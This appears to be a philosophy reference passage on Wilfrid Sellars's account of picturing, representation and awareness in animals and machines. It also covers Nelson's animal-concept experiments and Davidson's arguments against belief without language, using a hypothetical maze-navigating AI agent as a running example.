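Sellars addressed this problem in "Being and Being Known", a paper he gave to the American Catholic Philosophical Association in 1960. *The Identity of Knower and Known* (O'Callaghan, 2014) explains that Sellars's paper reworks the Thomist thesis that the mind is in some sense identical in form to the object it knows. Sellars replaced this identity with an isomorphism, or sameness of structure, which he kept separate from all questions of meaning and truth. He illustrated the idea with an "anthropoid robot of the future".

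The robot moves about and emits high-frequency radiation, and the reflections give it the layout of its surroundings and of its own body. It records on a tape what it detects. In section 37 of the paper, Sellars supposes that the tape contains several pairs of entries in which lightning at one place and time is followed by thunder a little later and a little further off, and no pair in which the lightning is followed by peace. The robot then prints a generalisation that thunder always follows lightning in this way. Its wiring must also cancel the generalisation if a conflicting pair turns up.

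Section 38 connects the tape with action. The robot prints resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A". When it prints "I shall now do A", its wiring makes it do A. The robot adjusts to its surroundings better and better as its tape fills.

In section 40 Sellars explains why the tape is a map. The patterns on it picture things because of how the rest of the robot adds to them, scans them and responds to them, which Sellars calls the robot's "physical habitus". Without the rest of the robot, the tape would be just a strip with marks on it. Similarly, the groove of a gramophone record pictures music only given the procedures for making and playing records. A maze agent's list of numbers, too, could picture which side the reward is on only because of how cues change the numbers and how the numbers affect which way the agent turns.

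In *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, Sachs (2021) relates the distinction between picturing and meaning to cybernetics, particularly Norbert Wiener's work on feedback loops, in which a system's output affects its later input. Unlike a tape that only accumulates entries, the robot's tape forms such a loop, because its entries guide movements and the movements bring new entries.

The robot is an imperfect example of a non-speaker because, although it talks to nobody, its tape contains what Sellars calls "sentences", some of them general. He also puts its "observations", "inferences" and "conduct" in quotation marks, and writes that if we permitted ourselves to talk about it in human terms, we would say it finds out more and more about the world. So in 1960 Sellars treated the robot's picturing as a fact, but he seems to have meant his talk of its knowledge less literally.

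### The missile and the use of maps

Two decades later, in *Naturalism and Ontology*, Sellars used the simpler example of a guided missile. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, explains that the missile uses an inner map to adapt its flight path to its surroundings. On his reading, a representational system consists of a map and a second part that combines representations of goals with pieces of the map to produce states that act directly on behaviour. This follows the pattern of a practical syllogism. For example, if the goal is to hit the target and the map shows the target to the north, the missile turns north.

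The goals have to come from somewhere else because, according to Sellars, maps contain neither logical connectives nor words for actions. A road map shows where Chicago is, but it doesn't direct anyone to go there. Koons and Sachs therefore ask how picturing could serve to guide action, as Sellars plainly intended, if pictures only describe.

Koons and Sachs find the answer in a kind of inference that Sellars accepted for theoretical reasoning but not for practical reasoning. People move from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is a mammal" without the extra premise "If Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal". If every inference needed a premise to license it, that premise would need another to license its use, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. Koons and Sachs argue that action needs no extra premise either. An animal that recognises edible berries goes straight on to eat them. Its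 state for a lion, considered only as corresponding to something, represents a brown lion crouching in tall grass. The state represents the lion as *dangerous* because of its links with other states and with flight. A theorist gets the purely descriptive map by ignoring what the animal does with it.

The difference between these two readings matters for agents trained by reward. On Brandhoff's reading, a representational system needs representations of goals that it can combine with its map. A simple maze agent may have none, because the reward shaped its responses during training and the agent need not represent it as a goal afterwards. On Koons and Sachs's reading, it could be enough that the agent's state leads directly to a suitable turn. Koons and Sachs say they are correcting Sellars, whereas Brandhoff's reading stays closer to what Sellars wrote about the missile.

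### Animals in "Mental Events"

In *Mental events*, Sellars (1981) turns from machines to animals. By his definition in section 56, which Akagi quotes, a representational state must come from a set of tendencies that enable an organism to map its surroundings, including itself, and to track on that map where it is and what it is doing. Sellars adds that natural selection can produce such systems, as it has in bees, and that humans are born with a primitive one. He also allows a form of awareness before language, which seems to conflict with his earlier thesis that all awareness of kinds and facts is linguistic.

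According to Akagi, a state must be structurally similar to a place to be a map of it. The state must also be connected with other map-states and with the animal's movements so that together they form something like "a strategy for finding" the place. Brandhoff quotes parallel conditions for objects and their characters. A symbol represents an object if it is the focal point of a strategy for finding that object, and a state represents something as having a certain character if the organism has a strategy for finding things of that character. Unlike an animal's map-states, a paper map meets these conditions only through the people who can use it, so Sellars calls it parasitical.

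Section 71 describes a representational system as a "perceiving–inferring–remembering–wanting–acting organism", in a primitive or a sophisticated form. Sellars regards these five features as essentially connected and holds that each contributes to what a state refers to and how the state characterises its object. Brandhoff calls this a radical holism and contrasts it with theories on which a symbol gets its content from a single natural relation, such as a causal or informational link to its object. Suppose one number in a network perfectly tracks which side the reward is on but affects nothing else. A theory that required only the informational link would count this number as a representation, but Sellars's would not.

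In section 72, Sellars explains how a state can have content without having the structure of a sentence. In "The reward is on the left", "the reward" refers to a thing and "is on the left" characterises it. Sellars argues that the states of animals without language do both without separate symbols. A name in Jumblese does too, since its shape picks out an object and its boldness characterises the object as red. He calls the separation of subject and predicate "superficial" in this respect, but, as O'Shea notes, he thought it makes more advanced operations possible, including negation and quantification. An agent with one state that is high for "left" and low for "right" can represent that the reward is not on the left only by representing it as on the right.

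Sellars denies, however, that teaching a rat to leap at panels with triangles painted on them is enough to show that it represents anything *as* a triangle. The rat would also need a tendency to move from the state it is in when it sees a triangle to another state that counts as a primitive way of representing the thing as, for example, three-sided or having pointed edges.

Sellars is willing to classify a state of the rat with the sentence "this is triangular" if the state functions enough like that sentence does in human thought. He therefore rejects, at least for some animals, a premise of the argument for courtesy, namely that a non-speaker has no states with the role of a sentence. He can also answer the critic who says that a state with no exact English equivalent has no content. He describes dot quotes, his device for naming a role by an English example, as "merely a useful dodge".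 When no English sentence fits, a theorist can still specify the role directly by giving the state's causes and its effects on other states and on behaviour.

On Akagi's reading of this concession, the rat can have a state that works like the sentence "this is triangular" but cannot think about the proposition that this is triangular. He admits that Sellars is vague and inconsistent on the point, since an earlier section of the same paper suggests that such states can stand for propositions.

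### Smoke and fire

From section 78 onward, Sellars distinguishes two types of representational system by how they infer. A Humean system infers by association, moving from "smoke here" to "fire nearby". An Aristotelian system can also use logical words, so it can combine "If smoke anywhere, then fire nearby there" with "smoke here" and conclude "fire nearby".

Both systems reach the same conclusion, but the Aristotelian one also represents the rule behind it. Akagi says that animals can infer in accordance with rules but not about them. A person can doubt that smoke always means fire, or defend the rule against somebody who doubts it. Koons and Sachs illustrate the contrast with a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies by eating one that tastes foul, whereas people can correct one another without needing that experience.

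Koons and Sachs think that most human thinking is still Humean inference from learned associations. People are distinctive because they can represent these associations as rules and hold one another to them. Some animals can also try out an action in imagination, as when a squirrel judges that a branch is too far to jump to. Koons and Sachs follow the psychologist Michael Tomasello in holding that such animals carry out logical operations without representations that correspond to "if" or "not". By this standard, a planning agent that computes the result of each turn before choosing one would still be Humean. Sellars's robot, which prints generalisations, has more in common with an Aristotelian system.

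### How a map can be wrong

In *Naturalism and Ontology*, Sellars raised an objection to his own account of picturing. Causal relations either hold or do not hold, and they cannot be correct or incorrect. Calling a map correct means judging it by a standard. If picturing is a purely natural relation, it seems that no picture could be incorrect, and the maze agent could never misrepresent where the reward is.

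Sellars replied that when people hold a principle of correctness, their behaviour shows a corresponding matter-of-fact regularity. For example, teachers encourage a child to respond to red things with "red" and discourage other responses. This produces a regular link between red things and utterances of "red", and picturing consists of such links. The links exist as a matter of ordinary fact, even though calling them correct is normative.

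Koons and Sachs acknowledge that many readers found this unsatisfying. Sellars wanted the correctness of pictures to explain the correctness of basic factual statements, but on this account the rules of language seem to determine which pictures are correct. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg defended picturing in 1974, gave it up by 1980 and accepted it again in 2007. Robert Brandom, who discussed the subject with Sellars, never understood how picturing was supposed to relate to rule-governed speech. He recalls that Sellars eventually admitted he did not clearly understand it either.

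Koons and Sachs propose a solution that relies on failed action. They imagine a woman, Isabella, whose map puts Chicago south of Urbana, so she drives south and does not reach Chicago. If she also represents matches as lighting when dipped in water, she ends up with a wet match. Isabella cannot step outside her representations to compare them with the world, but her failures give her a practical need to revise them, and such revisions tend to make them correspond to it better.

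This account plausibly explains what corrects a map, but less clearly what makes one wrong. In the running example, the reward is sometimes on the right even though most of the cues were on the left. The agent's turn then fails even though it used the cues in the best way available, and changing its method because of this one failure would make it worse. Only many trials can distinguish a bad method from bad luck. Training provides them, but the designers may then fix the network's weights, after which failure no longer changes how the agent responds to cues. If its states can still be wrong, the standard must come from its history rather than from ongoing correction.

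Akagi's interpretation allows for this. He emphasises that Sellars recognised rules about how things ought to be, such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour", as well as rules about what someone ought to do. Behaviour can satisfy a rule about how things ought to be if it is what Sellars calls pattern-governed, meaning that it shows a pattern because behaviour with that pattern was selectively reinforced. Bee dances qualify because natural selection shaped them, whereas the acceleration of a falling stone does not. A trained agent's turns also seem to qualify, since reward strengthened the tendencies that produce them.

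Koons and Sachs have a stricter notion of correctness. They say that a bird that eats a monarch butterfly suffers for it but has not broken any norm, and that other birds would not reproach it. On this view, the agent can fail but cannot do anything it ought not to have done. Akagi's weaker notion of correctness is enough for a false representation, as long as the state is a map. The notion is too weak without that condition, because a clock that strikes late is also incorrect but has no beliefs about the time.

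### Two schools of readers

O'Shea divides Sellars's successors into a left wing and a right wing. The left wing, which includes Richard Rorty, McDowell and Brandom, stresses norms and what Sellars called the logical space of reasons, in which people justify what they say. The right wing, which includes Ruth Millikan and Paul Churchland, stresses the scientific study of representation in nature.

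For Brandom, responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. A parrot may squawk "red" whenever it sees red, and a piece of iron responds to moisture by rusting. Having concepts requires commitments that one can be asked to justify, and a maze agent has none. Koons and Sachs think that such theories have difficulty with animals, which also lack these commitments but do seem to represent things. Brandom has a low opinion of Sellars's later work. According to Akagi, he likes to say that by *Naturalism and Ontology* Sellars had gone from his "mature" phase to his "meshuga" (crazy) phase.

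Akagi also discusses a more specific worry, which he attributes to Brandom among others. In 1956 Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that some states as free of concepts as sensations can justify beliefs. By attributing content to the states of rats, Sellars may seem to have accepted the myth himself. Akagi answers that the rat's state can have content without justifying anything. Sellars classifies the state by its role, but he doesn't expect the rat to justify anything, so he never places its state in the space of reasons.

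The right wing took up the natural side of Sellars's account. Millikan developed the idea of a proper function, which is roughly what past selection favoured a thing for doing. Akagi sees this as filling the place of pattern-governed behaviour in Sellars. Sachs reports that Churchland starts from human infants, who learn a great deal without language. Churchland argues that adult learning is the same in kind, so sentences are a poor model for cognition in general. He proposes a science of "epistemic engines", systems that use the information they already have to extract more from their senses. In his view, animals without language have maps that serve them well or badly, and it is less helpful to credit them with propositions that are true or false.

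The right wing would be more likely than the left wing to accept the onlooker's statement that the maze agent believes the reward is on the left, but Churchland would probably be an exception. He sees no evidence that ascribing propositional attitudes to infants is accurate or useful, so he would presumably rather say that the agent has a map than that it believes anything. Someone can therefore take an agent's representations entirely seriously and still refuse to describe them with "that" clauses. O'Shea thinks both wings lost something, since Sellars wanted a single account that covered norms and nature together.

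### The definition applied to the maze

The table applies sections 56 and 71 of "Mental Events" to the agent in the running example and to a similar agent without memory. This application is original to this reference.

| Condition | T-maze agent with memory | Memoryless agent |
|---|---|---|
| State of an organism | Only if machines may count | Only if machines may count |
| Manifests a system of dispositions | Yes, a small one | Barely; each observation leads straight to an action |
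| Constructs maps of itself in its environment | In part; it records the likelier side but not its own place | No |
| Locates itself and its behaviour on the map | No | No |
| Perceiving | Yes, in that cues change its state | Yes, in the same sense |
| Inferring | At most weakly, by association | No |
| Remembering | Yes | No |
| Wanting | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Acting | Yes | Yes |

The word "organism" should not rule out machines. Sellars used a robot and a missile as examples, and Brandhoff sees no reason why systems built quite differently from animals could not represent things.

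The junction looks the same to the memoryless agent whichever cues came before, so its state there is the same after four left cues as after four right cues, and it finds the reward only half the time. But its poor performance is not what disqualifies it, since the agent mentioned earlier that kept a coloured column in view also had no memory and still succeeded, because its surroundings provided the record that it lacked.

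It is harder to decide whether the agent with memory has a map. Suppose its internal state includes a number d, the left cues minus the right cues. The odds that the reward is on the left are then 3ᵈ to 1. Because d rises and falls with these odds, the two are similar in structure. But d corresponds to the strength of the evidence, not to the layout of the maze, and it does not include the agent's position.

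The agent's strategy for finding the reward is equally simple, since it consists of one turn. If the reward were in the left arm and an experimenter moved the agent, after the last cue, to a corridor that enters the junction from the opposite side, the reward would now be on the agent's right. An agent with a map of the maze and a way to tell where it was would turn right. One that had stored only "turn left" would go to the wrong arm, and the agent doesn't need to store anything more to succeed in ordinary training.

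The example of the rat and the triangles suggests a way to test whether an agent makes inferences. When the agent gives the left arm a high value, it gives the right arm a low one, but this may not involve inference, because the agent may compute both values together from the same cues. If it found the left arm empty and then went to look in the right arm, without any training on that situation, it would have moved from one representation to another roughly as Sellars requires.

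It is doubtful that the maze agent wants anything, because it uses what it records for only one purpose. Koons and Sachs describe a rabbit that uses its map to get from the same landmark to shelter when it is in danger and to a berry bush when it is hungry. The maze agent has no needs that change in this way.

Sellars thought that the five features depend on one another, so having three of them would not be enough, although he allowed for primitive forms. The agent with memory is at best a very primitive case, and the onlooker would be safer saying that its state represents which side the cues favoured than that it represents where the reward is. The planning agent that turned round to look at a coloured cue is a better candidate. It uses a model to predict where its actions would take it, so it comes much closer to locating itself and its behaviour on a map, and it does so without sentences.

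## What awareness requires

A robot steers round a chair, and an onlooker remarks that it was aware of the chair. She could mean any of three things.

- *Sensing*: the robot felt or experienced something, as a person with toothache feels pain.
- *Selective response*: the robot did one thing because the chair was there and would otherwise have done another.
- *Awareness that something is so*: the robot took the thing in front of it to be a chair, or at least an obstacle.

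Responding selectively to something, sensing it, and being aware that something is so do not always occur together. A sleeper who pulls her foot back under the blanket responds selectively to the cold without being aware that the room is cold, and somebody who reads about a distant drought is aware that it is happening without sensing it. The robot clearly responds selectively. Sellars's arguments about language concern awareness that something is so, and he gave a separate account of sensing.

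### Learning what red is

In section 29 of the 1956 lectures, Sellars claims that "all awareness of sorts, resemblances, facts, etc." is "a linguistic affair". He calls this view psychological nominalism, and he arrives at it by discussing John Locke, George Berkeley and David Hume. These philosophers disagreed about how people think of general kinds. Locke was on the whole committed to ideas of triangles in general, whereas Berkeley held that every idea of a triangle is of a triangle with a definite shape. But all three assumed that just by having a sensation of crimson, a person is aware of crimson as a kind of colour that other things might share.

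Sellars removes this assumption with a small change to Hume's view. Suppose a child learns the word "red" by associating it with things that resemble one another. If the child must first be aware that the things are red, or that they resemble one another, the explanation is circular, because redness and resemblance are both general and awareness of general things is what it was supposed to explain. The association therefore has to form without any such awareness. Sensations of red may be essential in causing it, but the child does not have to recognise them as sensations of red.

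Sellars holds, however, that association alone does not give the child the concept, because nobody understands the word "red" without knowing a good deal else. He therefore rejects what the philosopher H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view", on which "red" means red because it has the grammar of a predicate and people utter it in response to red things. He also warns against imagining the child as an adult lost "in a strange forest on a dark night", who is already dimly aware of things, kinds and facts and needs only names for them. In section 31 he explains that psychological nominalism is chiefly the denial that a person has any awareness of this "logical space" before learning a language.

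This is a strong argument that sensations are not enough for awareness of kinds. It gives less support to the claim that only language can provide such awareness, because an inherited or trained system of connected states might also provide it, a possibility section 29 does not discuss.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of claim psychological nominalism is. Richard Rorty took it to be a remark about rules, not a theory of how the mind works. On his reading, a child gains knowledge at about age four much as people gain rights on their eighteenth birthday, through a change in their relations with others and not inside them. If Rorty is right, no discovery about an agent's network could show that the agent is aware that the door is open. O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, replies that Sellars did intend a theory of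 how the mind works. In another paper from the same period, Sellars defined psychological nominalism as the denial that thinking depends on a relation between minds and abstract entities such as redness. A scientist could in principle explain John's belief that it is raining without mentioning any such relation. Speech is not part of this definition, so a silent agent that was aware of facts would not be a counterexample to it.

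### Why a reliable report is not yet knowledge

Sections 35 to 37 of the lectures are about knowledge, which requires more than awareness of something as something. A man who mistakes a blue tie for a green one under a bad lamp has judged its colour, but he does not know what colour it is.

Suppose a man says "This is green" whenever he looks at a green thing in ordinary conditions, and not otherwise. Sellars argues that this remark expresses knowledge only if it has authority, meaning that it deserves to be believed. The man's reliability can give it authority, since anyone who hears him can infer that something green is there. But the man must also recognise this authority himself, which means he must be able to draw the same inference. He needs the concepts of green, of saying "This is green", and of standard conditions for seeing colours to do this. So, on Sellars's view, nobody can know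 by observation that something is green without also knowing general facts about which things are reliable signs of others.

This seems to lead to a regress, because people learn such general facts by observing particular cases. Sellars answers that the man must know *now* that his earlier remarks went with green things. He can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence even if he did not know then that the things were green. Sellars also argues that the objection misunderstands what people do when they call a state knowledge. He says they are placing the state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than giving an empirical description of it.

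A thermometer has authority in the limited sense that people can infer the temperature from its reading, but it recognises nothing about its readings. Nelson, in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, mentions a similar example from the philosopher Willem deVries, a car that reliably reports that its door is open. The parrot that says "red" whenever it sees red doesn't recognise anything about its reports either. Brandom objects that it cannot go on to conclude that the thing is coloured or that it is not green, so in his view it does not even have the concept of red. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, makes this objection plausible with the example of a child who reliably tells rabbits from other things but refuses to call them animals. We would have good reason to doubt that the child grasped what a rabbit is.

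The T-maze agent does slightly more than the thermometer or the parrot, because it combines evidence over time. After four cues on the left and two on the right, its value for turning left is 0.9, and an engineer who reads that number can infer that the reward is probably on the left. Training has also adjusted the agent to give each cue the right weight for its reliability, but that weight is fixed. The agent needs no state about how reliable the cues are, and it would give them the same weight if they became useless.

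Sellars may have asked too much even of people. Nelson reports that deVries and O'Shea both point out that perceptual knowledge would be rare among people who don't study epistemology if it required explicit knowledge of one's own reliability. They require only an implicit grasp, which O'Shea finds in the ability to distinguish how things are from how they look. Sellars had illustrated this distinction with a necktie shop where electric light makes blue ties look green. Someone who sees outdoors that a tie is blue, and knows that ties do not change colour when carried outside, learns to say indoors that the tie "looks" green, without claiming that it is green.

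The maze could include a counterpart to the shop's electric light, such as a blue lamp under which each cue has only a 60% chance of appearing on the side of the reward. Each left cue then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, so four left cues and two right cues give odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. An agent trained under both lights could learn to lower its estimate from 0.9 to 0.69 under the blue lamp. This might still be only a more complicated selective response, like that of a kitchen scale that subtracts the weight of the bowl. The agent would be more like the customer if it met a new light, found the reward on the wrong side several times, and from then on discounted the cues under that light while trusting them elsewhere.

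### The change of 1981

By the standards of sections 35 to 37, few non-speakers would know anything. Sellars had also held that non-speakers are aware of nothing, but he dropped that view in "Mental Events". In section 57 of that paper, which O'Shea quotes, he says that the idea of an inborn ability to be aware of something as something is "perfectly intelligible", and so is the idea of awareness before language.

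Taken literally, this contradicts section 29. O'Shea nevertheless regards it as a qualification that preserves the core of the thesis. In both the 1956 and 1981 accounts, a word or state has content only as part of a whole system. That system depends on linguistic norms in the 1956 account and, for animals, on biological function in the 1981 account. Mere contact with a thing does not make anyone aware of what kind of thing it is in either account. When O'Shea quotes section 57, he inserts the word "non-conceptual" in brackets before Sellars's "awarenesses", which assumes an answer to whether animals without language might have concepts.

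Other lectures that Sellars published in 1981 support the view that he had not abandoned his main argument. O'Shea quotes a passage in which Sellars still attacks "the most basic form" of the Myth of the Given, the assumption that a person who is directly aware of something belonging to a fundamental category is aware of it *as* belonging to that category. This assumption would be equally wrong for an agent. A number in the robot's network may rise whenever a chair is ahead, but the robot need not represent the chair as a physical object.

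Sellars therefore withdrew the claim that all awareness is linguistic, but he still denied, for the same reason as before, that sensation alone is enough for awareness. He also still held that only systems that can use words such as "not" and "all", or something equivalent, can be aware of logical space. On this view, an agent that cannot speak may be aware of something, but it needs more than a single state that reliably responds to chairs.

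### Crows, parrots and relations between relations

Nelson argues that Sellars's later position makes it possible to test animals for concepts. He restates psychological nominalism as the claim that awareness of abstract entities and relations is a *conceptual* affair. He starts from Sellars's view that "triangularity" is a device for talking about any word or inner state that plays the role of "triangular", much as "the lion is tawny" is about individual lions. It does not name an additional thing in the world. Nelson infers that an animal aware of something abstract must have states that group or operate on its other representations. He calls these second-order representations, and the animal need not know that it has them. Picturing, the map-like correspondence on which Sellars based his account of animals, captures only particular things with their features and arrangement. Nelson therefore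 concludes that an animal has concepts if it can solve a problem that cannot be solved by picturing alone.

The problem he chooses involves the relations *same* and *different*. In 2021, Smirnova and colleagues published an experiment with crows and amazons, a type of parrot. As Nelson describes it, a bird saw a sample card and had to choose which of two other cards matched it. The birds learned to match by colour, then by shape, then by number. When matching by number, for example, a sample with a red square and a green triangle matched a card with a black circle and a blue rectangle, because each showed two shapes. It did not match a card with a single red square. The experimenters then tested the birds on matching by size, without having trained them to do so.

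Finally, the experimenters tested relational matching, in which the sample shares no colour or shape with the correct card. If the sample shows a blue cross and a green square, the bird should choose a card with a yellow triangle and a red circle over one with a yellow triangle and a red triangle, because the shapes on the first card differ, as they do on the sample. The experimenters gave the birds no training on such trials and did not reinforce correct choices differently from incorrect ones during the tests.

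| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| New cards for colour, shape and number | 79% |
| Size, where the cards matched in size alone | 82% |
| Size, where the cards matched in size and shape | 83% |
| Feature matching, mixed with relational trials | 75% |
| Relational matching | 73% |

Guessing between two cards would give 50%.

Nelson thinks picturing is enough for matching by features. He uses Jumblese, Sellars's language without predicates, to show why. If bold type stands for large things and italics for small ones, a bird that seeks the bold sign will match a large triangle to a large oval. If relations were pictured in the same way, with two names written close together when the things are the same and far apart when they are different, distance on the map could no longer represent distance in the world, which an animal needs to find its way. Nelson conjectures that any other physical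 arrangement of names would cause a similar problem.

Nelson adapts a further reason from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone handed a deck of cards and asked "How many?" cannot answer without knowing whether to count cards, packs or points. Likewise, nobody can say whether the cards are different without knowing in what respect, since they may differ in suit while all being cards. Nelson infers that "same" and "different" apply to other predicates, such as those for shape and colour, and not directly to things. A picture contains only things and their features, so relational matching would require more than a picture.

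### How much the birds' success shows

The conjecture about maps is doubtful when the map has plenty of room. A neural network may have hundreds of numbers in its internal state, so it can reserve one for "the colours differ" and another for "the shapes differ" without giving up any that it needs for distance. Let 1 mean yes and 0 mean no. In another of Nelson's examples, the sample shows a red circle and a yellow circle, which gives (1, 0). The first choice is a green square and a green cross, which gives (0, 1), and the second is a green square and a blue cross, which gives (1, 1). The sample differs from the first choice in both numbers and from the second in only one. A system that picks the more similar pair of numbers will therefore make the correct choice, the second, by treating the two relations as additional features to match.

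Nelson could answer that a number for "the shapes differ" is already a second-order representation, because the network computes it from its representations of the two shapes. This seems right by his definition. But a circuit of a few units can compute whether two inputs differ, and few people would say such a circuit has a concept. If second-order representations can be this simple, having them shows less than Nelson hopes.

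His explanation of the size test has a related difficulty. Since nobody had trained the birds to match by size, he suggests that they had learned to seek whichever feature the two choices do not share. That rule itself depends on a difference between the choices. If a bird can follow it without representing difference, perhaps it can also match relations without representing them.

Nelson reports another objection from an anonymous reviewer. In his later work, Sellars seems to distinguish speakers from other animals mainly by their use of logic, and the birds' success might not require logic. Nelson calls the objection substantial and leaves a full answer for future work. He suspects Sellars's notion of the logical should cover more than words such as "and" and "not", and asks what principle would separate second-order representations from logical ones.

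Some philosophers deny that any experiment could settle the matter. Michael Dummett seems to have held that nothing could show an animal without language to have concepts, and someone could reach a similar conclusion by treating concepts as normative and norms as beyond the reach of science. Nelson replies that this would allow "normative zombies", beings who act exactly as people do but whose actions never count as following a norm. Nobody could tell whether other people were normative zombies, so this way of defending the claim that only speakers have concepts has a serious drawback.

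### What the chimpanzees add

A follower of Sellars might still object that having a concept requires some knowledge, and that no animal can grasp its own reliability. Nelson answers with a 2016 study in which Krachun and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can distinguish appearance from reality. The experimenters first checked that the chimpanzees preferred larger grapes, then showed them how certain lenses worked. Finally, they used one lens to make a small grape look large and another to make a large grape look small.

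In one test, the experimenters blocked the chimpanzee's view while moving the containers, so that it could not simply keep track of the larger grape. In another, they put a large grape behind the magnifying lens and a medium one behind plain glass, so that an animal that had only learned to avoid the magnifying lens would choose wrongly. All the chimpanzees passed the tests with lenses. Half passed a test with a mirror that changed the apparent number of items, and five of seven passed a test with coloured filters. In an earlier experiment without a demonstration of the lenses, only five of fourteen had passed.

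These results are good evidence that an animal can discount how something looks without being able to say so. It is less clear that the chimpanzees understood anything about their own reliability, since they might have learned only how lenses change the look of grapes. Nelson also knows of no such work with birds, so his evidence for concepts and his evidence for knowledge come mainly from different animals. Chimpanzees have also passed relational matching tests, but those chimpanzees had been trained to use symbols, which complicates the comparison with animals that have no symbols. Nelson claims only that the results shift the burden of proof to those who assume that telling how things are from how they look requires language.

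### A relational test for an agent

Experimenters could adapt relational matching to a maze. The agent would see two shapes at the entrance and, at the junction, two more on each door. The reward would be behind the door whose shapes had the same relation as the two at the entrance. They would first train the agent to match single features. They would then fix its network's weights and switch to matching relations, so that the agent could not learn the new task from its rewards.

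The order of training would greatly affect what passing the test showed. An agent that had practised relational matching over millions of trials might rely on a circuit that reward had shaped for particular colours and shapes. Testing it with new shapes would rule out a memorised list of pairs, and testing it on a new dimension, such as size, would rule out a circuit that worked only for colour and shape. An agent that passed without practice on relations would have a general way of representing *same* and *different*. By Nelson's standard it would have these concepts, and it would be a serious candidate for awareness that two things are the same, though it might still be unable to judge its own reliability.

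The ordinary T-maze agent can do its task with a single number, the left cues minus the right cues, which does not represent how many cues there were on either side. So the agent need not compare two numbers, though it may seem to. This matters because Nelson has argued elsewhere that telling numbers apart is evidence of concepts in animals.

### Sensation and its model

An agent might pass all these tests and still not feel anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes counted sensing as a kind of thinking, along with wishing and believing. Sellars separates sensing from thinking, so his imaginary genius, Jones, needs one theory to introduce thoughts and another to introduce sensations.

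In sections 60 to 62 of the lectures, Sellars has Jones suppose that a person has an impression of a red triangle when she sees one, when an object merely looks red and triangular to her, and when there merely seems to be a red triangle in front of her. Jones models impressions on replicas of visible things, such as a red triangular wafer, and not on speech. He limits the comparison by adding that an impression is a state of the person, not an object inside her, and is not literally red or triangular. The relevant similarity is structural, because impressions resemble and differ from one another in ways that parallel the similarities and differences among visible colours and shapes. Sellars also warns against modelling an impression on someone's *seeing* a replica, since seeing that something is red already involves a thought.

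The model therefore does not involve speech. The argument for courtesy relied on the words after "that" classifying a state by the role of a sentence. "The agent feels pain" has no such words, so the argument does not apply to it. Being unable to speak does not by itself settle whether an agent has sensations.

Speech does matter as evidence, because Sellars counts both how things look to a person and what she does as evidence for impressions, and a non-verbal agent cannot say how things look to it. A researcher might find that the network's states for different colours resemble and differ from one another much as the colours do. That would match the structural side of Jones's analogy, but the codes a computer screen uses for colours have a similar structure, and hardly anyone thinks screens have sensations.

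Sellars expected a future science to describe sentient beings with two kinds of variables. The first kind would also apply to merely material things, while the second would apply only to sentient beings and correspond to the colours and other qualities that people ordinarily find in objects. If he was right, an agent could respond selectively, make maps and match relations without having any of the states that the second kind describes. Someone who thinks sensation depends only on how a system is organised will reject this possibility, but she still has to say which kind of organisation is enough, and she cannot find the answer in Jones's theory.

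## Belief without language

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and stands barking at the foot of a tree. Most people would say the dog believes the cat is in the tree. Donald Davidson, the best-known recent philosopher to disagree, argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs. If he was right, the maze agent has no beliefs either, however well it maps its surroundings.

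In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) uses "thought" for any state whose content can be true or false, including beliefs, doubts, desires and intentions. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. He accepts that creatures can do a great deal without them. For example, a fly evades a swatter because signals from its eyes go to two small gyroscopes that steady its flight, and it reacts far too fast to be thinking. He thinks animals can learn how to act without learning that anything is the case.

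### The cat in the maple

Davidson's first argument starts from how finely people distinguish beliefs. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man. A report of Sam's belief therefore conveys how he thinks of Franklin as well as whom he means. Nobody can say how the dog thinks of the cat. It may believe that the cat is in the maple, that the cat is in the tree, or that a small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard, and it would bark the same way in each case. Davidson concludes that without speech the evidence "will not be adequate to justify the fine distinctions" people draw between thoughts.

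Davidson meant only to undermine people's confidence in ascribing beliefs to the dog. Some critics took him to infer that the dog has no belief because nobody can find out which one it has. He denied making that inference, which would be a poor one.

David Armstrong replied that we usually mean less than this when we ascribe beliefs to animals. Someone who says "The dog believes the cat is in the tree" uses their own words to identify what the dog's belief is about, and leaves open how the dog thinks of it. The onlooker at the T-maze could likewise say that the agent takes a certain arm to be the rewarding one, without suggesting that it has the concept of an arm. Other philosophers, including José Bermúdez, think that experiments on what an animal can tell apart would narrow the choice further, especially if researchers stipulate that they are attributing no more than the experiments support.

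In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies objects to the argument that beliefs require language because their contents are definite. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, beliefs need sentences only if language alone can make content definite. She also questions whether all human beliefs have definite contents. The argument she criticizes limits how exactly an observer can report a non-speaker's belief, but it gives little reason to deny that the belief exists.

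### What else a believer must believe

Armstrong assumes in his reply that the onlooker can at least tell which thing the belief is about. Davidson challenges this in his second argument. He argues that to wonder whether she is seeing a black snake, a person must already have beliefs such as that snakes are animals, that they have no feet, that they are smaller than mountains, and that whatever is black is not green. There is no fixed list, but if she lacked enough of these beliefs, her thought would not be about snakes. The view that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs is a form of holism.

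Davidson imagines a creature that seeks sunny places, dries its things in the sunlight and puts on sunglasses. An engineer could easily build a machine that did the same, and Davidson thinks nobody would say the machine believes that the sun is shining. He would want evidence that the creature understands what it is for the sun to shine, and the creature could give that evidence only by showing that it can believe the sun is shining when it isn't.

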